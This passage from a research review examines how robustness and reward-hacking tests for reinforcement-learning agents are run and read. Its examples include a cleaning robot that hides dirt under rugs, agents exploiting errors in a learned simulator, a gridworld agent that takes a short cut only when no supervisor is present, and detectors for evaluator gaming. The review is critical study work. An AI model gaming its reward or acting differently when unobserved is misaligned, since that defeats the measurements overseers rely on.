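Zhao and colleagues tested a wider set of changes on five simulated tasks. Their most detailed results are for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on Walker2d. They added noise to the observations, actions or physics, or changed the robot's mass, the friction, the gravity and the wind for a whole episode. The table gives the mean returns at disturbance sizes of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the retention ratios calculated from them.

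| Disturbance in the test | Return at 0 → 0.2 → 0.4, trained without disturbance | Retention at 0.4 | Return at 0 → 0.2 → 0.4, trained at 0.2 | Retention at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 3,724 → 2,522 → 938 | 0.25 | 3,683 → 3,036 → 1,304 | 0.35 |
| Action noise | 3,679 → 2,096 → 920 | 0.25 | 3,597 → 3,044 → 1,952 | 0.54 |
| Physics noise | 3,756 → 3,134 → 2,529 | 0.67 | 3,762 → 3,225 → 2,660 | 0.71 |
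| Shifted physics | 3,725 → 3,229 → 2,462 | 0.66 | 3,418 → 2,985 → 2,468 | 0.72 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a disturbance of 0.4 in a sensor reading is not the same size as one of 0.4 in the robot's mass. Within a row, training with noisy observations or actions clearly helped, even when the test noise was twice as strong as the training noise. Retention can mislead, as in the last row, where training on varied physics raised the ratio from 0.66 to 0.72 because the policies became worse in the normal environment. The return under the largest shift was almost identical (2,462 and 2,468).

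Zhao and colleagues also asked whether a high training return predicts robustness. As PPO trained on Walker2d, its training return and its average score under disturbance rose together at first, but then the score under disturbance fell while the training return kept rising. They also compared seven variants of PPO on each task. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance, the variants with higher training returns tended to be less robust. With only seven data points, however, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance, and three of the 20 correlations are that strong.

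Reward exploitation also shows up as a training score that rises while another score falls. Here, both scores use the same reward, measured in different environments. A walker that increasingly fitted its stride to the exact training physics, without exploiting the reward, would produce the same curves. Without a measure of how the robot moved, the study supports a finding of brittleness but can't establish whether exploitation occurred.

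### Pushes and faulty sensors on a cart-pole

Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, ran a similar test on a simulated cart-pole, comparing the standard algorithms PPO and SAC and two methods, RARL and RAP, that train the agent against an adversary. Glossop disturbed the pole, the motor command or the sensors with random noise, a sustained push, a brief impulse or a repeating wave, and raised the strength of each disturbance until the policies failed. Every test began from the same starting state, and each score averages 25 runs of up to 250 steps.

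PPO was the most robust method overall, although the two adversarial methods were designed for robustness. Under a sustained force added to the motor command, PPO maintained its score up to about 5 newtons, well beyond the other methods. An impulse in the sensor readings had no effect on any policy even at very high strength, probably because it lasted only two steps. A wave in the same readings quickly made every policy fail.

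Glossop's scoring method distorted one of the comparisons. It averaged the reward over the number of steps in each run, and under very strong pushes SAC scored slightly higher than the others because it failed sooner. An agent trained on such a score might well learn to drop the pole. But SAC balanced the pole normally when nothing disturbed it, so its early failures were a sign of brittleness and its high score was a measurement error. Glossop found the problem by watching the runs.

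Glossop also trained PPO and RAP with noise and, unlike Zhao and colleagues, found that doing so rarely helped. Policies trained without noise usually did best even in noisy tests, and adding noise to the observations during training brought the reward close to zero. Doubling the training time did not fix this. Glossop suggests that the network may have been too limited to learn both the cart-pole and the noise, but did not test this. The two studies used different machines and different noise levels, so neither result is safe to generalise.

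### What current benchmarks disturb

Robust-Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, combines these tests in one benchmark with more than sixty tasks. It sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. An observation disruptor changes the state or reward the agent receives, an action disruptor changes the agent's command before it is carried out, and an environment disruptor changes the physics or the surroundings.

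The benchmark also has four modes of disturbance. Random noise and adversarially chosen changes can enter at any point in the loop. The other two modes are changes to the robot itself, such as lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, and changes to its surroundings, such as adding wind or moving an object. Only the environment disruptor can make these changes. Users can apply a change at every step, once per episode or at intervals, and can combine several changes.

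In the frozen-policy tests, Gu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to HalfCheetah's observations or actions. The returns of PPO and SAC fell quickly as the noise grew, and faster than when the agents had also trained with it. When the researchers compared methods designed for robustness, safety or teams of agents, they applied the disturbance during training as well. All of these tests measure return, so they show brittleness. The option to disturb the observed reward is of little use with a frozen policy, because the policy normally doesn't take the reward as an input. Corrupting the reward then changes the recorded score but not the agent's actions.

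A benchmark with so many options makes it easy to pick the perturbations that favour a new method. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) vary the torso's mass and the friction on Hopper because a well-known 2017 study of adversarial training did so, which they say rules out cherry-picking the parameters. They name no precedent for varying the damping and the gear ratio on their other task, the robot arm Reacher.

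The method applies to a trained agent that has also learned a model of what each action will do. At every step of the test, the agent uses this model to plan ahead, and the planner shifts each predicted state towards a worse one within a set radius. The agent then picks actions that hold up under these pessimistic predictions. The networks stay fixed during the test, but the agent no longer acts as the original policy would. With five training seeds and 20 episodes per policy, the method lost less return than the original policy under every perturbation tested.

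Reusing earlier perturbations prevents only one kind of bias in favor of a method. Herremans and colleagues tuned the radius and other settings by hand until robustness stopped improving. If they measured robustness on the same perturbations they later used for their reported results, the published gains are somewhat too high.

One of their checks does show exploitation. The agent learns several copies of its prediction model and normally stops planning ahead where their predictions differ, which is a sign that none of them has enough data. When the researchers removed this safeguard on Reacher, the planner did worse than the original policy because it chose actions that looked good only due to the model's errors. The original policy also did worse under perturbation, but that was ordinary brittleness rather than exploitation.

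### Changing the reward, or keeping it while the physics changes

Two other studies from 2026 report results under changed conditions that resemble frozen-policy curves but mostly don't measure how a frozen policy performs. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) test a learned reward function in *MAVRL*, inferring it from four kinds of simulated human feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and signals to stop. They then freeze the reward, change the environment and train new policies in it. In Acrobot they vary the relative length of the arm's two links, and in LunarLander, where a small craft must land safely, they increase the gravity and the wind.

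The resulting curves show whether training on a reward learned in one environment still produces the right behaviour in another. On Acrobot, the reward learned from all four kinds of feedback gave the steadiest results. On LunarLander, policies trained on this reward or on the one learned from demonstrations alone were much more robust than a policy that copied the demonstrations. But the copying policy was not retrained in the new conditions, while the others were, so part of that gap comes from retraining.

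Baur and colleagues score their policies on the true reward, which most perturbation studies lack. But their curves don't show how each policy scored on the learned reward, so readers cannot distinguish exploitation from a failure to learn.

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* changes the reward itself. For the walking robots, it randomly shifts the reward during training, which can make the reward favour moving backward. It then tests the trained policies under the original reward, which favours moving forward. Only the Reacher test uses policies trained under normal conditions and moves the target afterwards.

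Under a large shift on Walker2d, the method's average score on the original reward was −188, compared with −260 for a standard robust method. Without the shift, they had scored 3,386 and 2,862. Walker2d gives a bonus for every step the robot stays upright and deducts very little for effort, so a negative total suggests that the robots mostly travelled backward. They had learned behaviour that the altered reward favoured and the original one penalised, which fits the definition of reward exploitation. However, the researchers had deliberately built the fault into the training reward, so the result shows how well a method resists a known fault, but not whether agents exploit Walker2d's normal reward.

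### Why an easier task can be the sharper test

A drop in score is hard to interpret when a change makes the task harder, because even a policy that does the task properly may score lower. When a change makes the task easier, a policy that has learned the task should score at least as well as before, so a drop probably means the policy depended on something the change removed.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Atari video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They released HackAtari, which alters a game's memory while it runs to create more than 224 variations on 33 games. One variation stops all the cars on a road that the player's chicken has to cross. Another removes the monkeys and falling coconuts that threaten a kangaroo on her way to her joey.

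The best-understood case is Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position reveals the ball's height. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues found that trained agents used this paddle to work out where the ball was. In the simplified version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The agents' scores fall, even though the opponent is no stronger and the ball is still visible. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

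Delfosse and colleagues recruited about 130 people to check that the variations were easier in 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose on 13 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The trained agents lost most of their advantage over random play on many of the same games. Even the performance of IMPALA, the most resilient of the standard agents, dropped by more than 50% on 10 of the 15. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels performed better under colour changes but still did poorly under many changes to the rules.

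These results rule out difficulty as the cause of the drops, but brittleness could still explain them. Stopped cars are easier for a person to avoid, but a network trained only on moving cars may respond arbitrarily to still ones. The drop in Pong is more informative because the researchers had a specific shortcut in mind and removed only that.

A shortcut differs from reward exploitation. The Pong agent won its games in training by relying on its opponent's habits. The designers wanted it to win, so its true score there was high. The kangaroo game is closer to exploitation. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents put killing enemies ahead of reaching the joey, because punching enemies also earns points. If the rescue is the real goal, the score rewards the wrong behaviour even in the unmodified game.

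The same reasoning applies to control tasks. A longer pole falls more slowly and is easier to balance, so a CartPole policy that fails with one is probably tuned to the original pole. But an easier task can also hide an exploit. A longer track would give the drifting cart more room and raise its score, whereas a shorter one would expose the drift.

### Policies that exploit a learned simulator

The strongest evidence of exploitation comes from a test in which the training environment was a neural network. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a published system for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network predicts the robot's next state from its last 32 states and commands. It can generate long sequences of predicted motion by taking each prediction back in as input, so a policy can train in the network without a physics simulator.

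Singh rebuilt the network from a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking, then trained policies inside three rebuilt versions. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside these simulators, but in all 80 test episodes in a separate physics simulation of the robot.

Two controls help explain the result. The original developers' own policy fell only once in 80 episodes of the physics simulation, so walking there was possible. A policy trained with the same method inside the developers' released network fell in 10% of episodes. Its imagined return was 2.07, while the three policies that always fell had imagined returns of 3.79 to 5.13. The policies that looked best in training therefore did worst in the physics simulation, although the returns are not exactly comparable because each policy earned its return in a different simulator.

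The cause seems to be the recording. The robot never falls in it, so the part of the network that predicts falls had no examples to learn from. When given the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 seconds, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. Singh calls the result "model exploitation" because training found behaviour that the simulator wrongly treated as successful.

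Missed falls cannot be the whole explanation, because the released network also missed all eight such falls by its own policy. The policies differed more in how far they strayed from the recorded data. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the data as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released network. The problem was more than brittleness, because training had moved the failed policies into conditions where the simulator had little basis for its predictions. Singh made this diagnosis after seeing the failures, on one robot and without real hardware, so the exact cause is less certain than the falls.

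Singh further trained 18 copies of the released network on data from the physics simulation. All 18 became better at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Running the developers' policy inside each copy was a better guide than prediction accuracy, because the copies in which it followed its commands well tended to produce walking policies.

The study also found exploitation of the reward. In a larger experiment, Singh trained policies in the released network and in eight compressed versions of it. The two most damaged versions produced policies that stood still and ignored every command to walk. They never fell, and their average returns in the physics simulation were 9.9 and 9.7, the third and fourth highest of the nine. Singh then introduced a walking score, which gives each step the value

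$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - c \rVert^2 + (\omega - c_\omega)^2}{0.25}\right),$$

where v is the robot's velocity, ω is its turning rate, and c and c_ω are the values it was told to follow. A perfect step scores 1, an error of half a metre per second scores 0.37, and every step after a fall scores 0.

The developers' policy averages 0.942 on the walking score, and standing still averages 0.069. A lightly compressed version of the network had produced policies that averaged 0.39, but they sometimes fell, and their return was only 9.4. Robots that stood still therefore had a higher return than robots that walked, despite a lower walking score. If the walking score is the true reward, the two policies form a hackable pair of the kind Skalse and colleagues define, and both came from training.

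In another experiment, Singh trained a new simulator on six million steps of physics data. To keep the policy in familiar conditions, the reward included a penalty wherever several predictions of the next state disagreed. The penalty was larger than any reward the policy could get by walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately. Over 2,000 updates, the average length of an imagined episode fell from 228 steps to one.

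## Experiments with planted loopholes and a known true reward

Singh had to add a separate walking score to tell the robots that walked from the ones that stood still. In a planted-loophole experiment, researchers have such a score from the start. They deliberately put a flaw in the proxy reward, train agents on that reward, and score them on the true reward. Since the researchers know where the flaw is, they can count how often an agent uses it instead of inferring exploitation from a drop in return.

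A good design also trains some agents on the true reward to show what the algorithm can achieve with nothing to exploit. Otherwise a low true return might only mean that the task was too hard.

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test worlds with a hidden performance score alongside the visible reward. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt applied the idea to larger simulations in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote flawed proxy rewards for tasks such as traffic control and blood-sugar management, and found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than weaker ones.

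### A robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The board has 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. The robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that a cheap sensor reads as clean, which starts at 20 and can reach at most 24. The true reward is one point for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin.

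Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. An exploiter that covered all the dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0.0 on the true reward. An honest policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true reward. The proxy return therefore doesn't distinguish the two. Because both policies were hand-written, they show that the loophole exists but not that training would find it.

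After training for 500 episodes on one fixed layout, a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the future reward of each action, found the loophole. It scored 23 on the proxy reward and zero on the true reward, having covered two units of dirt and delivered none. Covering dirt raises the proxy score faster because a robot that picks up dirt has to visit the bin before it can pick up any more.

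To prevent this, Osei added a cost of one for each unit of dirt that the robot covers, and one more if the episode ends while it is still carrying dirt. In this gridworld,

$$\text{rise in proxy reward} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}.$$

Each unit of dirt delivered adds one to both the proxy and the true reward. Each unit covered, or still in the robot at the end, adds one to both the proxy and the cost. Capping the cost at K would therefore keep the true reward within K of the increase in the proxy. Osei subtracted twice the cost from the training reward instead of imposing a cap. The agent trained this way covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units.

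The penalty is probably not the only cause of the improvement. Half of the new agent's training data came from recordings of an honest policy. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote those recordings, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. The new agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and Osei reports only one final policy of each kind.

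The results also contain two small inconsistencies, neither of which affects the main finding that the DQN delivered nothing. Osei writes that the new agent abandoned no dirt, but it had a cost of one without covering anything, so it must have ended the episode carrying a unit of dirt. Osei also reports a rise of two for one agent and three for the other, although both finished with a proxy score of 23 on the same layout.

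### Checking experience before learning from it

Osei's penalty works only against exploits that the designer can name. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* proposes MCVL, a method that needs some experience in which the exploit never occurs, but no description of the exploit.

MCVL is an addition to algorithms that store their experience and learn from it repeatedly. Each stored item, called a transition, records one state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The method has five steps:

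1. Collect transitions that contain no exploit, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come.
2. Let the agent explore. If a new transition's reward is close to the reward model's prediction, store it as usual.
3. If the reward is surprising, make two copies of the agent. Train one with the new transition and one without it, for the same number of updates.
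4. Run both copies from the same starting states and score them with the current reward model and value function.
5. Keep the transition if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise discard it and restart the episode.

The score for a run of n steps is

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n, a_n),$$

where R̂ is the reward model, Q̂ is the value function and γ is the discount factor. In the gridworlds, each copy normally trained for 5,000 updates, and the score averaged 20 runs of 30 steps.

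In the game Box Moving, for example, the true objective is to push a box upwards. A cell at the bottom gives a spurious five points, and an agent that keeps pressing it pushes the box down. The copy that learns from those five points starts pushing the box down, which the existing reward model scores poorly, so MCVL discards the transition. In a harmless version, the agent can collect the five points while still pushing the box up, and MCVL keeps the transition.

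Both copies are necessary. In an early version, the researchers trained only one copy and compared it with the current agent, but the copy sometimes won just because it had trained for longer. Checking after a single update also failed, because one update barely changes the policy. By the time the policy does change, the reward model and value function have already learned to favour the exploit.

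The researchers prove a guarantee that assumes the score is always within ε of a policy's true return. If MCVL keeps a transition, the copy trained on it scored at least as well as the other copy, so its true return can be at most 2ε lower. This bound applies to one transition at a time, however, so an agent that accepts thousands of them could lose up to 2ε on each.

The researchers tested the method on three control tasks to which they had added spurious rewards. In Ant, a four-legged robot should run forward, and in Reacher, an arm should touch a target.

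| Task | What triggers the extra reward | Size of the extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | The arm's tip stays in one small hidden region for 15 steps | 50 points, once |
| Ant | Contact force above 400 while running faster than 3.5 | 10 times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | Front tip below −0.23 while running faster than 6 | 1 point per millimetre below zero |

The Reacher bonus imitates a button that tampers with the reward. The other two imitate sensors that overestimate speed when a robot lands hard or runs too close to the ground. The bonuses are very large. A cheetah running at a speed of 6 normally gets about 6 points a step, while the bonus is at least 230.

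Across ten training seeds per method, ordinary TD3 agents learned to exploit the bonuses. Agents with MCVL reached about the same true return as agents trained on the true reward, although their average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower. They did much better than policies that stopped learning after the first step, so MCVL did not prevent exploitation simply by preventing learning. Training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

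A further control shows that the checks in steps 2 to 5 were mostly unnecessary on these three tasks. The researchers trained the reward model on early, random behaviour, froze it, and let agents learn from its predictions with no checks. These agents matched the ones trained on the true reward on Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah, and on two of the four gridworlds, so using a reward model that had never encountered the bonus was usually enough protection.

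The checks made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, a gridworld in which the agent loses points for taking a short cut only when a supervisor is present. The true reward always penalises the short cut. Without the checks, nine of ten agents did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward.

One of the unchecked Ant agents exploited a loophole that nobody had planted, which was a set of errors in the frozen reward model. The model predicted a return far above anything achievable while the true return collapsed. The researchers could recognise this failure because they were recording the true reward. Singh's policies that walked only inside a learned simulator showed the same kind of failure.

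MCVL would not catch a cart drifting slowly towards the edge in CartPole. It checks a transition only if the reward is surprising, by at least 2 points on Ant and HalfCheetah, and the drifting cart earns the usual one point at every step. The MCVL paper describes a related limit with a boat-racing game in which an agent circles to collect boosts and never finishes the course. If the reward model has already learned that boosts are valuable, MCVL will accept the circling. On the control tasks, MCVL also ran its trial policies in the real simulator. A physical robot would need a learned simulator instead.

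### Discounting rewards that look uncertain

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports one of the largest reductions in exploitation, 93.6%. The method, UARD, assumes that a misleading reward will usually be one on which estimates disagree. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value, and three simulated human annotators rate the reward. The agent then chooses actions by the score

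$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\,\bigl(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\bigr)}.$$

μ is the mean of the five estimates, σₘ is their standard deviation, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. Singha set λ to 2 and both α and β to 0.5, so the agent divides the value by 1 + σₘ + σₕ. If both standard deviations are 0.5, an action with a value of 10 scores 5.

When values are negative, the formula makes uncertain actions look better than they are. For example, an action worth −10 would score −5. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values. A second proof, that learning converges, applies to a different rule, which discounts each reward instead of the value and keeps the discount fixed during learning.

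The main tests use gridworlds of 6×6, 8×8 and 10×10 cells. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the episode, and each ordinary step subtracts 0.1. One, two or three cells are traps, which add 4 points to the proxy reward per visit but reduce the true reward. In the last 100 training episodes on the largest grid, DQN visited traps an average of 4,289.5 times and UARD 274 times, a 93.6% reduction. CQL, CPO and TRPO, which are more cautious algorithms, did no better than DQN.

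UARD's mean reward was only 1.23. Singha calls this "intentionally low" because the agent avoids the high-reward traps, and treats trap visits as the main measure. Avoiding traps explains why UARD earned less than DQN's 165.87, but not why it earned less than the reward of about 8 that an agent would get by walking straight to the goal.

The published numbers show what happened. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent visits traps v times without ever reaching the goal. Its reward is then

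$$4v - 0.1\,(100 - v).$$

| Method | Trap visits per episode | Reward from the formula | Reported reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 42.895 | 165.87 | 165.87 |
| CQL | 43.666 | 169.03 | 169.03 |
| CPO | 43.011 | 166.35 | 166.35 |
| TRPO | 43.590 | 168.72 | 168.72 |
| UARD | 2.740 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

The formula matches all five results to the last digit without any reward for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal even once in a hundred episodes would have added at least 0.1 to the mean. So UARD avoided most trap visits but didn't do the task. An agent that spread its time evenly over the 100 cells would spend 3% of its steps in the three traps, or about three visits per episode, which is close to UARD's 2.74. An agent that never left the starting corner would have cut trap visits by 100%. A low exploitation count can thus make a policy that does very little look better than it is, as a retention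 ratio can for a policy with little return to lose.

The match also implies that episodes lasted 100 steps, whereas Singha gives a limit of 80 for this grid. Another table lists different counts for the same grid and the same 100 episodes, with 10 trap visits for UARD and 141 for the baseline. The 92.9% reduction is similar, but UARD's count is 27 times smaller, and Singha does not explain the difference.

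The results on the 6×6 grid are also hard to reconcile. UARD's true return is −4.0, which is what an agent would get by using all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap. But its proxy return is 9.1, and an agent that avoids the trap can get that only by reaching the goal. Singha defines the "alignment gap" as the difference between the two returns, which would be 13.1, but reports 3.2.

The annotators also make the traps easier to detect. According to the appendix, each annotator's rating is the true reward plus random noise, and one annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps, compared with 0.2 elsewhere. High disagreement therefore marks the traps by design. Averaging the ratings would also have revealed that the traps were bad, since the ratings centre on the true reward. The five value estimates helped on their own. When Singha removed the annotators' disagreement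 from the formula, trap visits on the small grid still fell from 16.2 to 4, compared with roughly zero for the full method.

Singha's other main claim is that UARD keeps safety violations near zero when the annotations are noisy. As noise rose from 0% to 30%, the baseline's average rose from 6.2 to 23.4 violations, while UARD's rose from 0.3 to 0.4. Singha does not define a violation in this test. More noise makes the annotators disagree more everywhere, so UARD discounts more rewards and gives the agent less incentive to pursue any of them. An agent that did almost nothing would also have few violations at every noise level. To rule this out, Singha would need to show how often UARD reached the goal at each level.

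The noise also favors the method because it affects each annotator separately. If all three annotators made the same mistake about a trap, they would agree and the discount would disappear. Singha acknowledges that real annotators have biases and fatigue that the simulated ones lack, and that too strong a discount can stop an agent from exploring. Singha says the latter happens mainly when λ is above 10, but the 10×10 results suggest that it already happened at λ = 2.

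For the walking robots, Singha did not plant a loophole or measure a separate true reward. The "aligned" level for Walker2d is a return of 110, taken from a policy trained with a penalty on sudden joint movements, and the level for Hopper is 42. Singha reasons that agents with higher returns were exploiting the physics by vibrating their joints or holding odd postures, and reports inspecting their policies by eye.

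These are very low scores for either robot. In the standard version of Walker2d, a robot earns 110 points by standing still for 110 of the episode's 1,000 steps, and the PPO policies that Zhao and colleagues trained averaged about 3,700. Singha's baselines reached about 350, which looks less like severe exploitation than like a robot that falls a little later. UARD stayed near 110, so it met the target by scoring lower. A count of joint vibrations or a measure of posture could have supported Singha's reading, but the study reports only return.

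### Detecting exploitation across many tasks

The cleaning robot and the trap grids each contain one or a few known flaws. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to detect exploitation automatically in 15 environments. These included Atari games, gridworlds, four MuJoCo robots and three environments built to encourage exploitation. They collected 15,247 episodes from five learning algorithms and wrote six detectors. One detector compares the proxy reward with the true objective, and another checks whether the correlation between the two is weakening. The other four look for strange rewards, unusual sequences of actions, impossible scores and interference with the reward code.

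Of the episodes the detectors flagged, 78.4% were real cases of exploitation (precision), and the detectors found 81.7% of all real cases (recall). These figures come only from the 2,156 episodes that three experts had labelled. For the other 13,091, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as exploitation if at least three detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and use those episodes only to explore general patterns.

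The experts found exploitation in 21.3% of their episodes, or about 459. At the reported rates, the detectors would find about 375 of these and raise about 103 false alarms. Precision depends heavily on how common exploitation is. If it occurred in only 2% of episodes and the error rates stayed the same, the detectors would find about 35 of 43 real cases and raise about 128 false alarms, so roughly one flag in five would be correct.

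A panel of experts chose energy efficiency as the true objective for the MuJoCo robots over several rounds of voting. A robot that runs fast and burns energy does what the standard reward mainly encourages, but may count as an exploiter under this objective. If efficiency means total energy used, a robot that stands still would do best. The experts' figure of 16.2% exploitation in the MuJoCo tasks therefore depends on accepting efficiency as the true objective.

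The detectors also need information that is often missing outside an experiment. When Shihab and colleagues removed one detector at a time, performance fell most without the two that use the true objective. Anyone who could measure the true objective throughout training could use it as the reward. The researchers acknowledge that their approach requires a well-defined objective.

The study also included a planted-loophole experiment, with 600 training runs in five custom environments. The runs varied in how closely the proxy matched the true objective, how often the agent received rewards, and how complex the reward was. A closer match had the largest effect, reducing the rate of exploitation by 31.2 percentage points. Frequent rewards reduced it by 18.7 points, while complex rewards raised it by 9.4. The first result is nearly true by definition, since a proxy closer to the true objective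 leaves less to exploit. The effect of frequent rewards is more informative, because a frequent reward can be just as flawed as a rare one.

In January 2026, the team revised the work under a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The original surveys how often exploitation occurs and presents a set of detectors for reinforcement learning. The revision centres on one method, the Evaluator Stress Test, and extends the subject to language models. It treats reward hacking as one case of a wider problem in which a system exploits weaknesses in its evaluator without getting better at the intended task.

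### What a planted loophole leaves unknown

These experiments can't be used to estimate how often ordinary rewards contain loopholes, because the loopholes were planted. The experts' 21.3% comes partly from environments designed to produce exploitation, so the same agents would have produced a different figure in a different set of environments.

Planted loopholes may also be unusually easy to detect. The cheetah's bonus is almost 40 times its normal reward and switches on suddenly, which is the kind of change MCVL checks for. An unintended flaw may give no more reward than the intended behaviour at any single step, as with the drifting cart, or its reward may grow so gradually that the reward model learns to predict it. A defence that fails against a large planted bonus is unlikely to do well against subtler flaws, but success against the bonus is much weaker evidence of how it would handle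 them.

The true reward in these experiments is usually the standard reward without the planted flaw. In the modified HalfCheetah, a robot that ignored the bonus and slid along on its back would still receive the full true reward. Agents trained on the true reward could therefore be exploiting it in ways no one measured. The cleaning gridworld avoids this problem because delivering dirt to the bin is the whole task, but this is possible only because the task is small enough for Osei to list every possible outcome.

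### Combining planted loopholes with perturbation tests

No published study seems to combine a planted loophole, a change to the physics after training and a measure of how much return the policy keeps. An MCVL experiment in Absent Supervisor comes close. It increased the number of supervisors from one to ten after the reward model's initial training, and MCVL became less consistent at rejecting the exploit even though the change was purely visual. However, the experiment tested the defences of an agent that was still learning, not a frozen policy. Singha disturbed an agent's state in one experiment and planted an inflated reward in another, but did not combine the two or calculate how much return the agent kept.

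The modified Reacher would suit such a study. Researchers could train one group of policies with the hidden 50-point button and another on the true reward, freeze both groups, and then move the button. Any policy that had learned to hold the arm at the old position would lose its 50 points. The move would not make the task harder or lower the returns of policies that didn't use the button. Making the arm heavier would be a useful comparison because it could lower both groups' returns while leaving the exploit intact. Because Reacher's normal rewards are negative, the researchers would have to report the absolute drop in return instead of a simple ratio.

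With many seeds in each group, this experiment would measure how often a perturbation test flags a policy known to exploit its reward, and how often it wrongly flags one that does not. So far, perturbation studies have had to assume these two rates or ignore them.

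## Searching for the worst case, and proving that it exists

Tests with random perturbations estimate a policy's average performance. A policy that does well on average can still fail from a few starting states or under a few sensor errors, which random tests may never include. Researchers therefore also search for failures directly, and on small tasks they can sometimes prove that one exists.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much random testing can miss. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using almost 300,000 episodes for each. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than the training took.

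The agent fell often early in training, so the researchers used data from that period to train a second network to predict the chance of a fall from each starting pose. They then drew many ordinary starting poses, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median search took 33 episodes. The method could miss a kind of fall that never happened early in training.

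A search that favours dangerous poses exaggerates how often the agent falls, but the researchers could correct for this. If the search makes a pose 100 times more likely than usual, a fall from that pose counts as one hundredth of a fall:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t.$$

Here p(x) is the normal probability of starting pose x, q(x) is its probability in the search, and c is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. This method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, while random testing needed 510,000.

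### Searching for bad starting states

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for failures that never end. They trained a deep neural network on each of two tasks, then fitted simpler controllers to its actions and tuned them to raise their return. Some of these were networks with 10 or 25 neurons, and others were short formulas, which engineers can read and check. For the pendulum, they also tested a formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published in 2021:

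$$a = -7.08\sin\theta - \frac{13.39\sin\theta + 3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta} + 0.27,$$

where a is the torque, θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. Its mean return was −150, almost the same as the deep network's −149.

The search and proof have five steps:

1. Choose a controller, a simulator and a penalty that measures how badly a run goes. For the pendulum, the penalty is the reward with its sign reversed.
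2. Use an evolutionary algorithm to find starting states with a high total penalty. It tries a batch of states, then draws the next batch closer to the worst ones.
3. Rank the states it finds by their penalty.
4. Check each bad run for a loop, where the system returns almost exactly to an earlier state, and refine the loop numerically.
5. Try to prove that an exact loop exists close to the refined one. If there is no loop, prove bounds on the run itself.

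A run is "persistent" if it stays more than a set distance from the target state for the whole episode. A persistent loop, or periodic orbit, stays beyond that distance forever.

### From a computed loop to a proof

Computers round numbers, so a loop that seems to close might slowly drift instead. The proofs use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, so every calculation gives a range certain to contain the true answer.

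In a loop, each state must lead to the next, and the last must lead back to the first, allowing for full turns of the pendulum. Cyranka and colleagues write these conditions as one equation, G(x) = 0, where x lists every state in the loop. They start from the approximate solution x̄ and study the map

$$T(x) = x - A\,G(x),$$

where A is approximately the inverse of G's derivative. Any point that T leaves in place is an exact loop.

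Interval arithmetic gives a bound Y on how far T moves x̄, and two bounds, Z₀ and Z₂, whose sum limits how much T can stretch distances within a radius r* of x̄. If

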